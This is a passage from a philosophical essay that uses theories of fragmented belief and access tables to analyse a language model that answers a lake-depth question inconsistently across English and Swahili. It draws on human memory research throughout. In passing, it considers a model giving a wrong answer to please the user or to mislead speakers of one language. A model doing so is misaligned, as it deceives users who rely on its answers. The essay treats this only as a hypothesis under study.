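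In a passage quoted in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, Stalnaker adds that such a person need not switch between the two states. Both can be stable and present at the same time, and appear in different kinds of situation. This fits language models well. Two users can ask model A about the lakes at the same moment, one in English and one in Swahili, and A has both tendencies even when nobody is asking it anything.

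Donald Davidson also divided the mind, but he did so to explain irrationality. Davidson (2004), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, describes irrationality as "a failure within the house of reason", which only a rational creature can suffer. One of his main examples is weakness of will, in which someone acts against their better judgement. According to *Davidson on Actions*, he holds that a strong desire causes the action without being a sufficient reason for it, and the partition is meant to explain how one mind can contain that inconsistency. John Heil doubts that a partition is necessary. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* discusses Heil's example of someone who insults a student against their better judgement. Heil thinks the desire to insult the student may have more force than the person thinks it deserves.

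Neither Lewis's mistake about Princeton nor model A's about the lakes is of this kind. Nothing suggests that A judges Baikal to be deeper and then denies it in Swahili because some other motive overrides that judgment. If A worked out the right answer in a Swahili conversation and then gave the wrong one to please the user, Davidson's partition would be relevant. In the ordinary case, we need only describe which information guides which answers.

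### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, offer a precise way to describe how the information available to one mind can vary. They start with the reverse phone book, which contains the same information as an ordinary one but is sorted by number. Computer hackers prized these books in the early 1980s because they could find the name behind a number in seconds. Finding it in an ordinary phone book could mean reading hundreds of pages.

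Human memory can be lopsided in the same way. Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, whom he rarely sees. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans, scratches his head and can't answer. Elga and Rayo describe him with an *access table*, which pairs each *elicitation condition*, a type of situation in which the subject must use information, with the information available in it:

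| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives an apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

An ordinary belief report can't do the same job. Jack should be able to answer both questions if he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, and neither if he doesn't. Even if he has no belief until a question prompts it, something about him beforehand must explain why the name brings the answer to mind so easily. If that something is a memory, the theory must still specify which questions bring it back. Elga and Rayo conclude that it is hard to avoid tying information to conditions in some way.

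The *access account* of a divided mind is the view that we describe it by saying which information is available in which situation, whatever the mechanism. Elga and Rayo compare this with the attitude of a book buyer who wants fast delivery and doesn't care whether the shop keeps the book in a warehouse or prints it to order. A table can therefore credit a person and a language model with the same information even if they work very differently inside. "Information" here includes false information, so the tables for models A and B are:

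| Elicitation condition | Information available to A | Information available to B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks in English | Baikal is deeper | Tanganyika is deeper |
| Someone asks in Swahili | Tanganyika is deeper | Baikal is deeper |

Model C, which wavers in both languages, needs only one row, with no settled information about the lakes.

Jack's table has a gap where A's has a falsehood. Many of the errors that researchers find in a second language, such as wavering or incoherent answers, are more like Jack's gap. A small hint can fill such a gap. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people can spell "dreamt" and would recognise it as an answer, but still have to search for it. Adding an English name to a Japanese question helped some models recall a fact, and it may work in a similar way, by making information available without supplying it. If the table held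 a falsehood instead, the hint would also have to displace the answer already there.

We can predict actions from a table once we add what the subject wants. Jack can deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but he can't greet her by name through the door of 23-H. In Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), each row contains a full set of degrees of belief, and a rational subject does whatever has the highest expected value according to the row for its current situation. Suppose A's degree of belief in P is 0.95 in its English row and 0.10 in its Swahili row. A bet that costs 0.50 and pays 1 if Baikal is deeper has an expected profit of 0.45 in English and an expected loss of 0.40 in Swahili. According to the row for each language, A should accept the bet in English and refuse it in Swahili.

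The rule does not explain A's counts exactly. A subject that always chose the better option would say yes in all 20 English trials and no in all 20 Swahili trials, but A said yes in 19 and no in 18. The three stray answers must have another cause, such as random token sampling.

### Two witnesses with swapped dispositions

Elga and Rayo's main argument against simpler descriptions, which draws heavily on Schwitzgebel, concerns a witness to a crime. When she looks at line-ups, she confidently picks out men with thin, bearded faces. When she works with a police sketch artist, she confidently produces a fat, beardless face. If we say she believes the culprit had a beard, we will wrongly predict her sketches, and if we say she believes he had none, we will wrongly predict her choices from line-ups. If we say she is unsure, we will expect her to hesitate, and she doesn't.

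Saying that she believes both leaves out which belief guides which task. Suppose a second witness picks beardless men from line-ups but sketches bearded ones. He also "believes both" and is just as confused, yet the police would need to treat the two witnesses quite differently. An access table captures the difference by showing which information each witness can use for each task.

Models A and B are related in the same way. Someone choosing a model for a geography class in Dar es Salaam would want B if the lessons were in Swahili and A if they were in English, and being told "it believes both" wouldn't help them choose. This argument doesn't refute the claim that A has two beliefs, but anyone who adds the conditions in which each belief guides A's answers has written an access table, along with a hypothesis about what explains it.

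Philosophers sometimes call belief a map by which we steer. On this picture, a divided mind has several maps and steers by different ones at different times. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) observes that a list of the maps would not distinguish Lewis from a counterpart who had the same two maps of Princeton but used each one where Lewis used the other. We therefore need to pair each map with the situations in which the subject uses it, as an access table does.

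Egan also argues against giving the subject a single inconsistent map. It is hard to see how anyone would act on one, since no action would satisfy your desires if P and not-P were both true. Lewis acted sensibly rather than at random, using one consistent map in some places and another in others. Model A's answers are just as orderly within each language.

The situation alone may not determine which map guides someone. Egan adapts Stalnaker's example of a shrewd chess player who plays expertly while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice about their games. Different information guides his moves and his advice at the same time. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with a visual disorder who can't turn a card to match the angle of a slot, or say what the angle is, but holds the card correctly when she puts it through the slot. The rows of a table therefore have to specify the kind of response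 as well as the circumstances.

For a language model, then, "in Swahili" could refer to the language of the question or of the answer. A researcher could separate the two by asking A in Swahili to reply in English, and in English to reply in Swahili. If A denied P only when it replied in Swahili, "in Swahili" in the row should refer to the answer. The *Fair Fact-Checking* test kept the answer language fixed by using the same two answer words throughout.

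Keeping information apart can be useful. Egan points out that nobody needs to think about the streets of New Brunswick while driving around Baltimore. Confining the results of an unreliable source to a few tasks can also limit the damage they do. A model could reasonably use its information about Swahili grammar only when it deals with Swahili, but users may need the depth of a lake in any language. Still, if A's Swahili sources were wrong about the lakes, its divided state would be better than giving the false answer to everyone.

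### How finely should the conditions be divided?

We could give model A one row for each language, or one for each wording of each question. With enough rows, a table can fit any behaviour. Egan's *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) raises this worry, noting that some pairing of information with situations will always match what a subject does. Even more pairings will match if the subject's goals can also vary from row to row. We could then explain A's Swahili answers by saying that it has the right information but wants to mislead Swahili speakers.

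Elga and Rayo set two competing requirements. The conditions should be fine enough to capture as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible, and coarse enough to describe those dispositions systematically. Elga and Rayo allow that different purposes may call for different tables.

Model A's 40 answers show why both requirements matter. Suppose each of the 40 questions had a slightly different wording and the wording made no difference. We can build tables with one row, two rows or 40 rows, use the frequency of "yes" in each row as a forecast, and score the forecasts by squared distance as before (lower is better). We then ask the same 40 questions again:

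| Table for model A | Score on the old answers | Expected score on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| One row | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| Two rows, one for each language | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 40 rows, one for each wording | 0 | 0.138 |

The 40-row table fits the old answers perfectly, but only because it records every stray answer as a settled tendency. Its error on new answers is twice that of the two-row table, and it gives no prediction for a wording of the question that isn't among its 40 rows.

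The result would be different if the wording of the question mattered, as it does for people. In Egan's example, Lucille can't say what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* was called, but answers "yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. A table for Lucille needs separate rows for open questions and yes-or-no questions. A's Swahili row would also need splitting if, in Swahili, A denied P in answer to a yes-or-no question but answered "Baikal" when asked which lake was deeper. The reason for splitting it would be to predict new answers better, not to tidy up the old ones.

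"Asked in Swahili" is thus a reasonable row to start with, and each further division needs its own justification. Egan mentions two other ways to limit the number of rows. One is to require them to correspond to real divisions in the subject's mental machinery, and the other is to require the whole interpretation to make sense of the subject as an agent. Elga and Rayo reject the first requirement because they want to stay neutral about mechanisms. Staying neutral is convenient for language models too, but it isn't necessary, since researchers can look inside the network and check whether a proposed row corresponds to anything there.

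### Is one row enough for belief?

An access table isn't stated in terms of belief, so we need a further principle to get from the table to an ordinary belief report. The obvious candidate is what Elga and Rayo call ROW BELIEF, the principle that to believe a claim is to have access to it in at least one elicitation condition. This closely resembles Lewis's definition, on which one fragment is enough for belief. Lewis later tentatively proposed a counterpart for knowledge.

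Elga and Rayo find ROW BELIEF tempting but do not endorse it. They think the relation between a table and a person's beliefs is too messy for any simple principle. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that it is appropriate to ascribe a belief to a divided subject when the table predicts enough of the dispositions people ordinarily associate with that belief.

The case of A and B shows why ROW BELIEF is unattractive. It implies that each model believes both that Baikal is deeper and that it is not, which is the same uninformative description that the two witnesses were meant to discredit. It also sets a very low standard for belief. A model that affirmed a fact in Catalan and denied it in 49 other languages would believe it, just as a model that affirmed it in all 50 would.

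The rule of thumb avoids these results but gives no definite answer about A. Two rows that disagree may not add up to enough of either pattern. The table records everything needed to judge this, but it doesn't determine how much is enough. If A affirmed P in every language except Swahili and relied on it in a wide range of tasks, most people would probably say that it believes P and has a blind spot. They probably wouldn't say so if it denied P in half of all languages.

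### Norby's objection

Aaron Norby (2014) thinks that talk of fragments explains nothing. In *Against fragmentation*, he discusses a man called Magellan, who has three inconsistent beliefs about the streets of his town and has never brought all three to mind at once. Norby doubts that anything in psychology corresponds to Magellan's fragments. Memories come to mind in response to cues, and a cue can bring up one memory but not another even when both belong to the same system. For example, a picture of an octopus may remind you of what you know about octopuses but not of your beliefs about spiders.

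This need not trouble Elga and Rayo, whose rows are not supposed to correspond to parts of the mind. But Norby has a further argument against those who use fragments only as a model. They might propose a law that if you believe P, and the fragment containing P is active, you will tend to act as if P were true. This law can predict something only if we can tell when a fragment is active. According to Norby, to call a fragment active just means that it is guiding your behaviour, which includes a tendency to act as if its contents were true. The law then reduces to the claim that when you tend to act as if P were true, you tend to act as if P were true.

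For language models, the objection is fair against anyone who explains A's denials by saying that its "Swahili fragment" is active, when the only evidence for this is the denials themselves. Specifying the condition independently of the answer avoids this circularity. Anyone can tell whether a question is in Swahili before the model replies, so "When a question is in Swahili, A will act as if Tanganyika were deeper" is a real prediction that an afternoon of testing could refute.

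Norby anticipates this reply. He argues that if we discover the actual conditions in which beliefs come into play, those discoveries will explain the behaviour without any need for fragments. He is partly right. Once we have a well-tested table for A, calling the second row a fragment adds nothing. But it matters that the table lists information rather than replies. From "A says no to this question in Swahili", we can predict only that A will give the same reply again. From "Tanganyika is deeper", we can also predict how A will rank the lakes, how much cable it will recommend for each, and how it will answer when someone reverses the question. A table is informative if a few rows correctly predict many such new answers, which a mere redescription of past behaviour can't do.

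Norby's other complaint is that the account can't distinguish belief from mere acceptance. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I talk as if it were to keep the conversation going. A weak version of the fragment theory requires only that I act as if the tooth were gold in some circumstances, so it implies that I believe the tooth is gold. We have good reason to worry about this with language models, since they readily go along with what a user takes for granted.

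The complaint is decisive against ROW BELIEF, because a single row could record something the subject merely accepts. It is weaker against a whole table. My table also has a row for being asked whether the tooth is really gold, and the information there is that it isn't. Mere acceptance therefore shows up as a narrow row surrounded by rows with contrary information. To test A, someone could ask in Swahili which lake is really deeper, make clear that they have no opinion of their own, and say that an expedition depends on the answer. If A switched to Baikal, its earlier denials would look like acceptance. If it kept denying P across many such tasks, those denials would look much more like belief.

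This reply partly agrees with Norby, who favours the traditional view that believers act on what they believe in a wide range of circumstances. The reply also relies on a wide range of circumstances to tell belief from acceptance. By the traditional standard, A may not believe either claim about the lakes. But as Norby admits, the traditional view does not account for the Magellan case, and it also does not predict which answer A will give next.

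### Are the rows too coherent?

Elga and Rayo assume that the information in each row is consistent and includes whatever follows from it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that this puts too much information in each row. On their assumption, if one of Lewis's fragments contained the beliefs that the street ran east-west and that the railway was parallel to it, it also contained the conclusion that the railway did not run north-south. But Lewis may not have worked this out, and so may never have been inclined to say it or act on it.

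The paper's alternative explains such lapses by limits on processing, without dividing the subject's beliefs. It borrows a machine from Stalnaker that takes in two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together these results determine whether the sum is even, but the machine's behavior can't depend on that until someone adds a third component to combine them. The missing step explains the machine's limitation without attributing two opinions about the sum to it. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, also regards fragments as a crude simplification. A weak chess player can combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and the failure is often in retrieving information in the form a task requires.

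Suppose that model A, when asked in Swahili, gives the correct depth of each lake but still answers that Tanganyika is deeper. A coherent Swahili row could not contain both depths and that answer. We would have to split the row into one for recalling depths and one for comparing lakes, or else say that A has the right information in Swahili but fails to combine it. If A only fails to combine the depths, asking it to write down both before comparing the lakes should produce the right answer. If A has contrary information about which lake is deeper, it may repeat the wrong answer or change one of the depths to fit.

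Limits on processing explain gaps and hesitation well, and so explain much of what researchers count as inconsistency, but they explain model A less well. A model that failed to combine two numbers would have no obvious reason to pick the same wrong lake 18 times in 20. Something has to supply the wrong answer, such as a false statement in the model's Swahili training texts or a general tendency to favour lakes that those texts often mention.

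### What would make language a useful row?

To test whether the language rows are useful, a researcher would have to choose them before seeing the answers they are meant to predict. The researcher could fill in the table by asking A about the lakes in a few wordings in each language, then use it to predict A's answers to new wordings and to tasks that don't mention depth. They would then compare the accuracy of these predictions with that of predictions from coarser and finer tables.

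The tasks that do not mention depth are especially important. Imagine two versions of model A that give identical answers to direct questions. In Swahili, one advises an expedition to pack the longer cable for Tanganyika, and the other advises packing it for Baikal. "Asked in Swahili" is a good row for the first version, because it uses the same false information in everything it does in that language. For the second version, the row should be "asked in Swahili to compare the depths", and the rest of its behaviour in Swahili should be grouped with its behaviour in English.

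The language rows are justified only if language explains the answers better than other conditions that tend to accompany it. If A denied P to anyone who mentioned living in Tanzania, even in English, the row should refer to the user's location. For some facts, the form of a name may matter more than the language of the sentence around it. For the Japanese questions that OLMo-2 answered correctly only with an English name added, "asked without the English name" may be the more useful condition. The form of the name is unlikely to explain the answers about the lakes, because Swahili speakers also call them Baikal and Tanganyika.

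When language does pass these tests, the table can be very compact. Suppose a researcher tests 1,500 claims in English and Swahili, using ten wordings and three tasks in each language, producing 90,000 answers. If language is the only condition that matters, and the model's information differs between the languages on 15 per cent of the claims, a table with 1,500 entries for English and 225 exceptions for Swahili would predict nearly all the answers. Most of the information would belong to both fragments, like Lewis's belief that the street and the railway were parallel. If the exceptions also had something in common, such as a connection with East Africa, the list would be even shorter.

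The evidence so far suggests that most facts do not need separate entries. Piratla and colleagues estimate that switching languages usually affects how reliably a model gives its favoured answer, not which answer it favours. Separate entries would be useful for the minority of facts on which a model consistently favours different answers in different languages.

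## Does the model store two separate beliefs?

An access table shows that model A uses different information in English and Swahili, but it doesn't explain why. The most literal explanation is that A has two beliefs about the lakes and stores them in different places. This applies the *storage account*, the view that a divided mind holds beliefs in separate, independently accessible stores. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) defend such a view of human minds in *The Fragmentation of Belief*. Lewis, Stalnaker, and Elga and Rayo take no position on how minds store beliefs, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum offer fragments as a hypothesis about how memory works, which experiments can support or undermine.

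### Five theses against the web of belief

Their target is the *web of belief*, a metaphor that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine. On this picture, all of a person's beliefs belong to one network, and the whole network guides everything the person thinks and does. Your beliefs about pop music could then affect your beliefs about palaeontology, for example if you learned both from someone who turns out to be a liar. Bendaña and Mandelbaum break the metaphor down into five theses and oppose each with one of their own:

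| Subject | Web of belief | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | *Unity*: one database holds every belief | *Isolation*: separate data structures hold beliefs, and the mind can access each independently |
| Conflict | *Consistency*: when one belief changes, the others adjust to fit it | *Inconsistency*: a conflict within a fragment sets off a revision, but a conflict between fragments need not |
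| Revision | *Quineanism*: revision responds to the whole set of beliefs | *Locality*: revision normally happens in one fragment at a time |
| Copies | *Uniqueness*: the mind keeps no duplicates | *Redundancy*: several fragments may hold copies of one belief |
| Resistance to change | *Conservatism*: the beliefs that resist most are those whose loss would force the most other changes | *Multiple resistance*: the beliefs that resist most are those with the most copies |

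They don't claim that any philosopher accepts all five theses of the web, only that many models of the mind take them for granted.

If isolation is true of model A, the model always has both an English store and a Swahili store, but a question in Swahili activates only the Swahili one, which records Tanganyika as the deeper lake.

The inconsistency thesis explains how the two records could coexist. In people, a contradiction within one fragment causes the discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and the person relieves it by changing or setting aside one of the beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest, more speculatively, that when something activates two conflicting fragments at once, the mind deletes or isolates the weaker belief and merges the fragments. For A, this would most obviously happen in a bilingual conversation that drew out both answers, where A might notice the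 conflict and settle on Baikal. But developers usually stop changing a network's numbers before they release it, so the next user to ask in Swahili would get the old answer. A lasting repair would require further training, but the basic training task rewards a model for predicting the next word of a Swahili text even when the text is wrong about the lakes.

Locality implies that correcting A in one language would leave its answer in the other unchanged. Researchers can check this by changing a fact in one language and testing it in others. Redundancy concerns the facts on which A's answers agree. In Lewis's account, the belief that Baikal is in Siberia could be a single belief that belongs to both fragments. A model with redundant stores would have two copies of that belief, and training could change one without changing the other.

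Bendaña and Mandelbaum illustrate multiple resistance with the belief that one is a good person. People defend this belief more fiercely than arithmetic, though giving up arithmetic would force far more changes to their other beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's explanation is that beliefs about oneself have copies in a great many fragments. If the same holds for language models, a fact stored separately under 50 languages should be harder to dislodge than one stored under two. A test would have to control for frequency, because a fact that appears in 50 languages probably also appears more often in the training text, and that could entrench it even if the model had only one copy.

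### Is language an irrelevant change of context?

If all of a person's beliefs form a single web that guides every answer, a change irrelevant to the task should not normally affect what the person recalls. If beliefs sit in separate fragments, such a change can activate a different fragment and produce a different answer to the same question. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that fragments form around the places where people learn things. If you learned the word "pusillanimous" in a café named Bar Bert, you should recall more quickly that cowards are pusillanimous when someone has just mentioned the café.

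Changing the language of a question about lakes looks like an irrelevant change of this sort. English and Swahili speakers who ask how deep Lake Baikal is want to know the same thing, and the correct answer is the same. For other questions, the language matters. Someone who asks in Swahili what number to call for an ambulance is probably in East Africa, so a model with a single consistent set of beliefs could reasonably give them a different number than it gives someone who asks in Finnish.

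Changing the language changes the wording of the question as well as its context. The English and Swahili questions share little except the names of the lakes, so even if A had only one store, it could fail to connect the Swahili words with what it has stored. A better test would keep the question in English and change only what comes before it. For example, a researcher could chat with A in Swahili about cooking and then ask in English which lake is deeper. If Swahili makes A draw on a separate store, A should sometimes make the same denial in English.

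Even if a language model's beliefs are fragmented, the fragments could be divided by the style of the text rather than by language. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) cites a finding by Calderon and colleagues that leading models can recite many facts when the prompt resembles a Wikipedia article but not when it is a question in the same language.

### Renewal

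Bendaña and Mandelbaum use conditioning experiments as part of their evidence that people and animals store information by context. A rat learns in one chamber that a signal precedes an electric shock, and comes to fear the signal. In a second chamber, the experimenter repeats the signal without the shock until the fear disappears, which is called *extinction*. When the rat returns to the first chamber, the fear comes back, which is called *renewal*. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reports renewal after eight conditioning trials and 84 extinction trials, though the rats had stopped showing fear after about 20 extinction trials. Other experimenters have found renewal after more than 160 extinction trials.

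On the storage account, the rat has a separate fragment for the first chamber. It did not use that fragment while learning in the second chamber that the signal was safe, so the original association stayed intact.

Bustamante, Uengoer and Lachnit found something similar with people's yes-or-no answers in *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* (2016). They asked 46 students to imagine being a doctor whose patient often has stomach trouble after eating out. On each trial, a student saw the name of a restaurant and a picture of a food, predicted whether the patient would fall ill, and learned the result. One food made the patient ill ten times in restaurant A and then did no harm ten times in restaurant B. A picture of one drink, either coffee or wine, came before most of the trials in A, and a picture of the other drink came before most of the trials in B.

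The students then made predictions about the same food in a third restaurant. Those who first saw the drink from restaurant A predicted illness more often in the third restaurant than in B, but those who first saw the drink from B showed no such difference. A second experiment, with 58 students, produced the same pattern even though each drink now came before illness and good health equally often.

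The students' switch from "yes" to "no" when an incidental picture changed resembles model A's behaviour, but the students need not have contradicted themselves. A food can be bad in one kitchen and fine in another, just as a signal can be dangerous in one chamber and harmless in the next. Even in the second experiment, a student could have learned a consistent rule that the food causes trouble after one drink but not the other. But Lake Baikal can't be deeper than Tanganyika in English and shallower in Swahili. Renewal is therefore good evidence that context affects what people and animals retrieve, but weaker evidence that they store both a claim and its denial.

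Bouton's own explanation also relies less on separate stores. He compares the signal to an ambiguous word such as "Fire!", which means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. Extinction gives the signal a second meaning without erasing the first, and the context determines which one the animal retrieves. Both memories could belong to one system. In support of his explanation, Bouton reports that a cue from the extinction sessions reduces renewal. *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal* (Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa, 2025) reports the same effect in college students. Not everyone shows renewal. *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect* (2020) puts the usual share at 45 to 65 per cent of participants when the task involves no fear.

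### People who contradict themselves

A better parallel to model A would involve a fact that can't vary with context. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe an experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders were in the room where the fire started, and the next withdrew the claim. Ten minutes later, over 90 per cent of participants could recall the correction, yet 90 per cent still referred to the paint or the gas somewhere in their answers. For example, when asked why the fire was so intense, one participant replied, "The pressurized cylinders."

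Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original report and the correction, and that the type of question determined which belief they used. Their theory can explain this by placing the two reports in different fragments, such as one about the causes of the fire and another about corrections. But the choice of fragments is flexible, and the experiment provides no independent evidence of which fragment held each report.

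Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, looked for contradictions among beliefs that people already had. They gave 500 American adults sets of three related questions, one of which was:

1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

Half of the participants answered the questions in this order. The others answered in reverse, so they had just thought about mammals and hair when they reached the question about whales. Participants could always say that they didn't know, and the researchers never counted a set containing that reply as inconsistent. Answers were inconsistent in 20.5 per cent of the sets in the first order and 8 per cent in the reverse order. When participants then saw their three answers together, those who had contradicted themselves were much more likely to want to change something.

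Some apparent contradictions come from reading a question in two ways. Someone may say that all ducks lay eggs and that male ducks do not, because the first question made them think of kinds of duck and the second made them think of the sexes. In a second experiment, with 274 people, Sommer and Lombrozo compared questions like these with the original kind, such as the whale set, and asked participants whether the problem was their answers or how they had interpreted the questions. Among those who gave inconsistent answers, 42 per cent said the problem was their answers for questions like the whale set, compared with 8 per cent for questions like the duck set. On the strictest count, 8 per cent of all participants contradicted themselves, wanted to revise an answer, and said the answer had been wrong.

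Sommer and Lombrozo argue that we don't need fragments to explain this. If fragments correspond to topics, the three questions about whales should draw on the same one, and if every statement has its own fragment, fragments explain nothing. They propose instead that people check beliefs for consistency only when those beliefs come to mind together, because checking everything would be impossible. The conflict about whales appears only when all three beliefs are compared, and someone with just 1,000 beliefs would have about 166 million sets of three to check.

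Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that their fragments correspond to where people learned things rather than to topics. You might have learned about mammals at school and formed your impression of whales at an aquarium. This would explain the result, but it would count as a prediction only if someone had found out where each participant learned each fact. Sommer and Lombrozo accept that current theories of fragmentation may be too undeveloped to make specific predictions about their questions.

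The whale experiment also suggests that someone can deny a claim without having stored a belief that it is false. Some participants may never have considered whether whales have hair, and may have answered no because they pictured a smooth grey animal. Model A could likewise produce its Swahili "no" when asked, from a loose association between Tanganyika and great depth in Swahili texts, without having stored any comparison of the two lakes. A failure to check for consistency would explain why A never corrects this answer, but not why it favours the wrong lake in the first place. A limit on processing wouldn't explain that either.

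### Bilingual memory

Bilingual people are the closest human comparison. Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism*, review evidence that people recall something more easily in the language they learned it in. One of the researchers grew up in Moldova and can easily recall a childhood phone number in Romanian but struggles to give it in English. Another went to school in Argentina and can recite the multiplication table only in Spanish.

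In a 2006 experiment that the review describes, Marian and Fausey taught English-Spanish bilinguals material from biology, chemistry, history and mythology in one of their languages. They answered more questions correctly when the test was in the language of the lesson. This held only for those about equally proficient in both languages. The reviewers suggest that for the others, the extra effort of working in the weaker language probably made language less useful as a cue.

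The following year, Marian and another colleague tested general knowledge in 20 native Mandarin speakers who had later learned English. One question asked them to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance. Participants were more likely to name the Statue of Liberty when the interviewer asked in English and a statue of Mao when asked in Mandarin. Across all the questions with two right answers, they gave the one they had learned in Mandarin 72 per cent of the time when asked in Mandarin and 49 per cent when asked in English.

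That shift is sizeable but much smaller than model A's near-complete reversal. It also involves no contradiction, since both statues fit the description. When a question had only one right answer, such as the capital of Sichuan province, matching the languages made no significant difference to accuracy. The question about the lakes also has only one right answer.

These experiments show two effects of language on memory, and neither is the one we find in A:

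| Effect of changing the language | Human example | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A different item comes to mind | Naming Mao in Mandarin and Liberty in English | Asked for any deep lake, the model names Baikal in English and Tanganyika in Swahili |
| Less comes to mind | Recalling a phone number in Romanian but not in English | The model ranks the lakes correctly in English and guesses in Swahili |
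| The speaker denies what they affirm in the other language | None in these experiments | Model A |

If researchers asked the participants in English whether the statue of Mao also has a raised arm, most would presumably say yes. A bilingual who said no in English and yes in Mandarin would be a true counterpart to A, and would support the idea of separate stores much more strongly.

The standard explanation of bilingual memory doesn't require separate stores. It holds that the language becomes part of the memory and later serves as a cue, as physical surroundings can. People remember a list of words better in the surroundings where they learned it, as Godden and Baddeley found with divers who learned words underwater. In another theory in the review, a bilingual has two verbal routes to information in memory, one through each language. If one fails, the person may still reach the memory by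 the other. This could explain many of the errors that language models make only in a second language, but it doesn't easily explain a firm denial.

### Can shared weights contain separate stores?

A language model uses the same network to answer questions in English and Swahili, and what it has learned is stored in the network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes information about truth in such models as spread over many overlapping features, with no explicit variable for each belief. So we shouldn't expect to find one group of weights that stores everything A believes in Swahili and does nothing else.

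This doesn't refute the storage account, which Bendaña and Mandelbaum present as a claim about how a mind processes information, regardless of how the brain carries it out. Two stores could be functionally separate and still overlap physically, as two programs can run on the same chip.

Howe and Wingate's experiments show that one network can learn the same material more than once. The researchers encoded ordinary English text with two to eight separate vocabularies. With vocabularies of 16,000 tokens, for instance, "lake" might be token 700 in the first, 16,700 in the second and 32,700 in the third. The vocabularies were therefore like languages with identical grammar and subject matter but no words in common. An ideal learner would work out the structure of English once and apply it to all of them.

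The models mostly failed to do this. One with eight vocabularies needed five times as many training steps as an ordinary model to reach the same prediction error, and models with more vocabularies also ended up with higher errors. This pattern held across six model sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion weights. Training alone did not produce a shared solution, although one was possible. When every copy of a word started training with the same internal values, a model with several vocabularies learned as efficiently as one with a single vocabulary.

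Howe and Wingate gave some models passages in one vocabulary followed by the same passages in another. These models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most cases they still learned each vocabulary largely separately. A model that can translate a sentence about Lake Baikal from English into Swahili may therefore fail to use what it learned from the English sentence when it answers in Swahili.

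Real languages should be easier to connect than these artificial ones, because they share names, numbers and borrowed words. To measure sharing between real languages, the researchers compared ordinary multilingual training with two benchmarks, one trained on a single language and one with a separate vocabulary for each language. Ordinary training fell between the two, which suggests partial sharing, though small models shared almost nothing early on. This supports redundancy in small models, but it doesn't show that large models keep separate copies of particular facts. Separate copies can agree, but they also allow contradictions to arise, since false statements in Swahili texts could alter one copy without changing the other.

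### Two stores, or one store with restricted access?

Even if we knew that A's Swahili answers never drew on the information behind its English ones, we might still wonder whether A has two stores or one store of which it can reach only half. In a footnote, Bendaña and Mandelbaum say there is no important difference. They identify databases at least partly by the patterns of access they allow, so two databases that a person can use only one at a time are equivalent to a single database of which the person can reach only half. They add that they have "absolutely no idea" how to tell whether limited access comes from poor search or poor organisation.

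This concession brings the storage account much closer to the access account. If separate patterns of access are enough for separate stores, the two rows of A's access table are already strong evidence that A has two stores. The storage account mainly adds the claims that revision stays within one store, that copies of a belief can come to differ, and that beliefs with more copies are harder to remove. These claims are about change, so answers from a model that isn't changing can't test them.

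Neuropsychologists have ways to distinguish lost information from information that is hard to reach. *Effects of Competition on Left Prefrontal and Temporal Cortex During Conceptual Comparison* (2025) summarises the usual contrast between semantic dementia, which destroys knowledge of what things are, and semantic aphasia, which makes that knowledge hard to retrieve and control. Patients with semantic dementia tend to fail on the same items across tasks. Patients with semantic aphasia fail on different items in different tasks, and a hint such as the start of a word often helps them. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (2015) describes their knowledge as still "in the system" but not always usable.

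By these standards, most of language models' errors in a second language look like access problems, since they vary between attempts and respond to hints such as an English name. A is harder to classify. Its Swahili denials are as consistent as the errors a storage deficit causes, but its English answers show that it hasn't lost the fact. A hint might restore the right answer in Swahili, but that would fit either account, because the hint could have given A access to a separate English store or improved its search of a single one. The criteria can conflict in patients too. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* (2014) reports on three patients who failed on certain items across tasks. They could name other items, but did much worse on those when the pictures appeared for only a fiftieth of a second.

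### What inspecting the network can add

Researchers can intervene in a language model far more precisely than in a brain, so they don't have to fully share Bendaña and Mandelbaum's pessimism. They could switch off small parts of A's network to look for one set that A needs for its Swahili answer about the lakes but not its English one, and another that it needs for the English answer but not the Swahili one. Each intervention would have to leave A's other answers in the same language unchanged, such as that Baikal is in Siberia. Otherwise, it might only have damaged A's ability to understand that language. Finding both sets would be good evidence that the two answers rely on independently accessible information.

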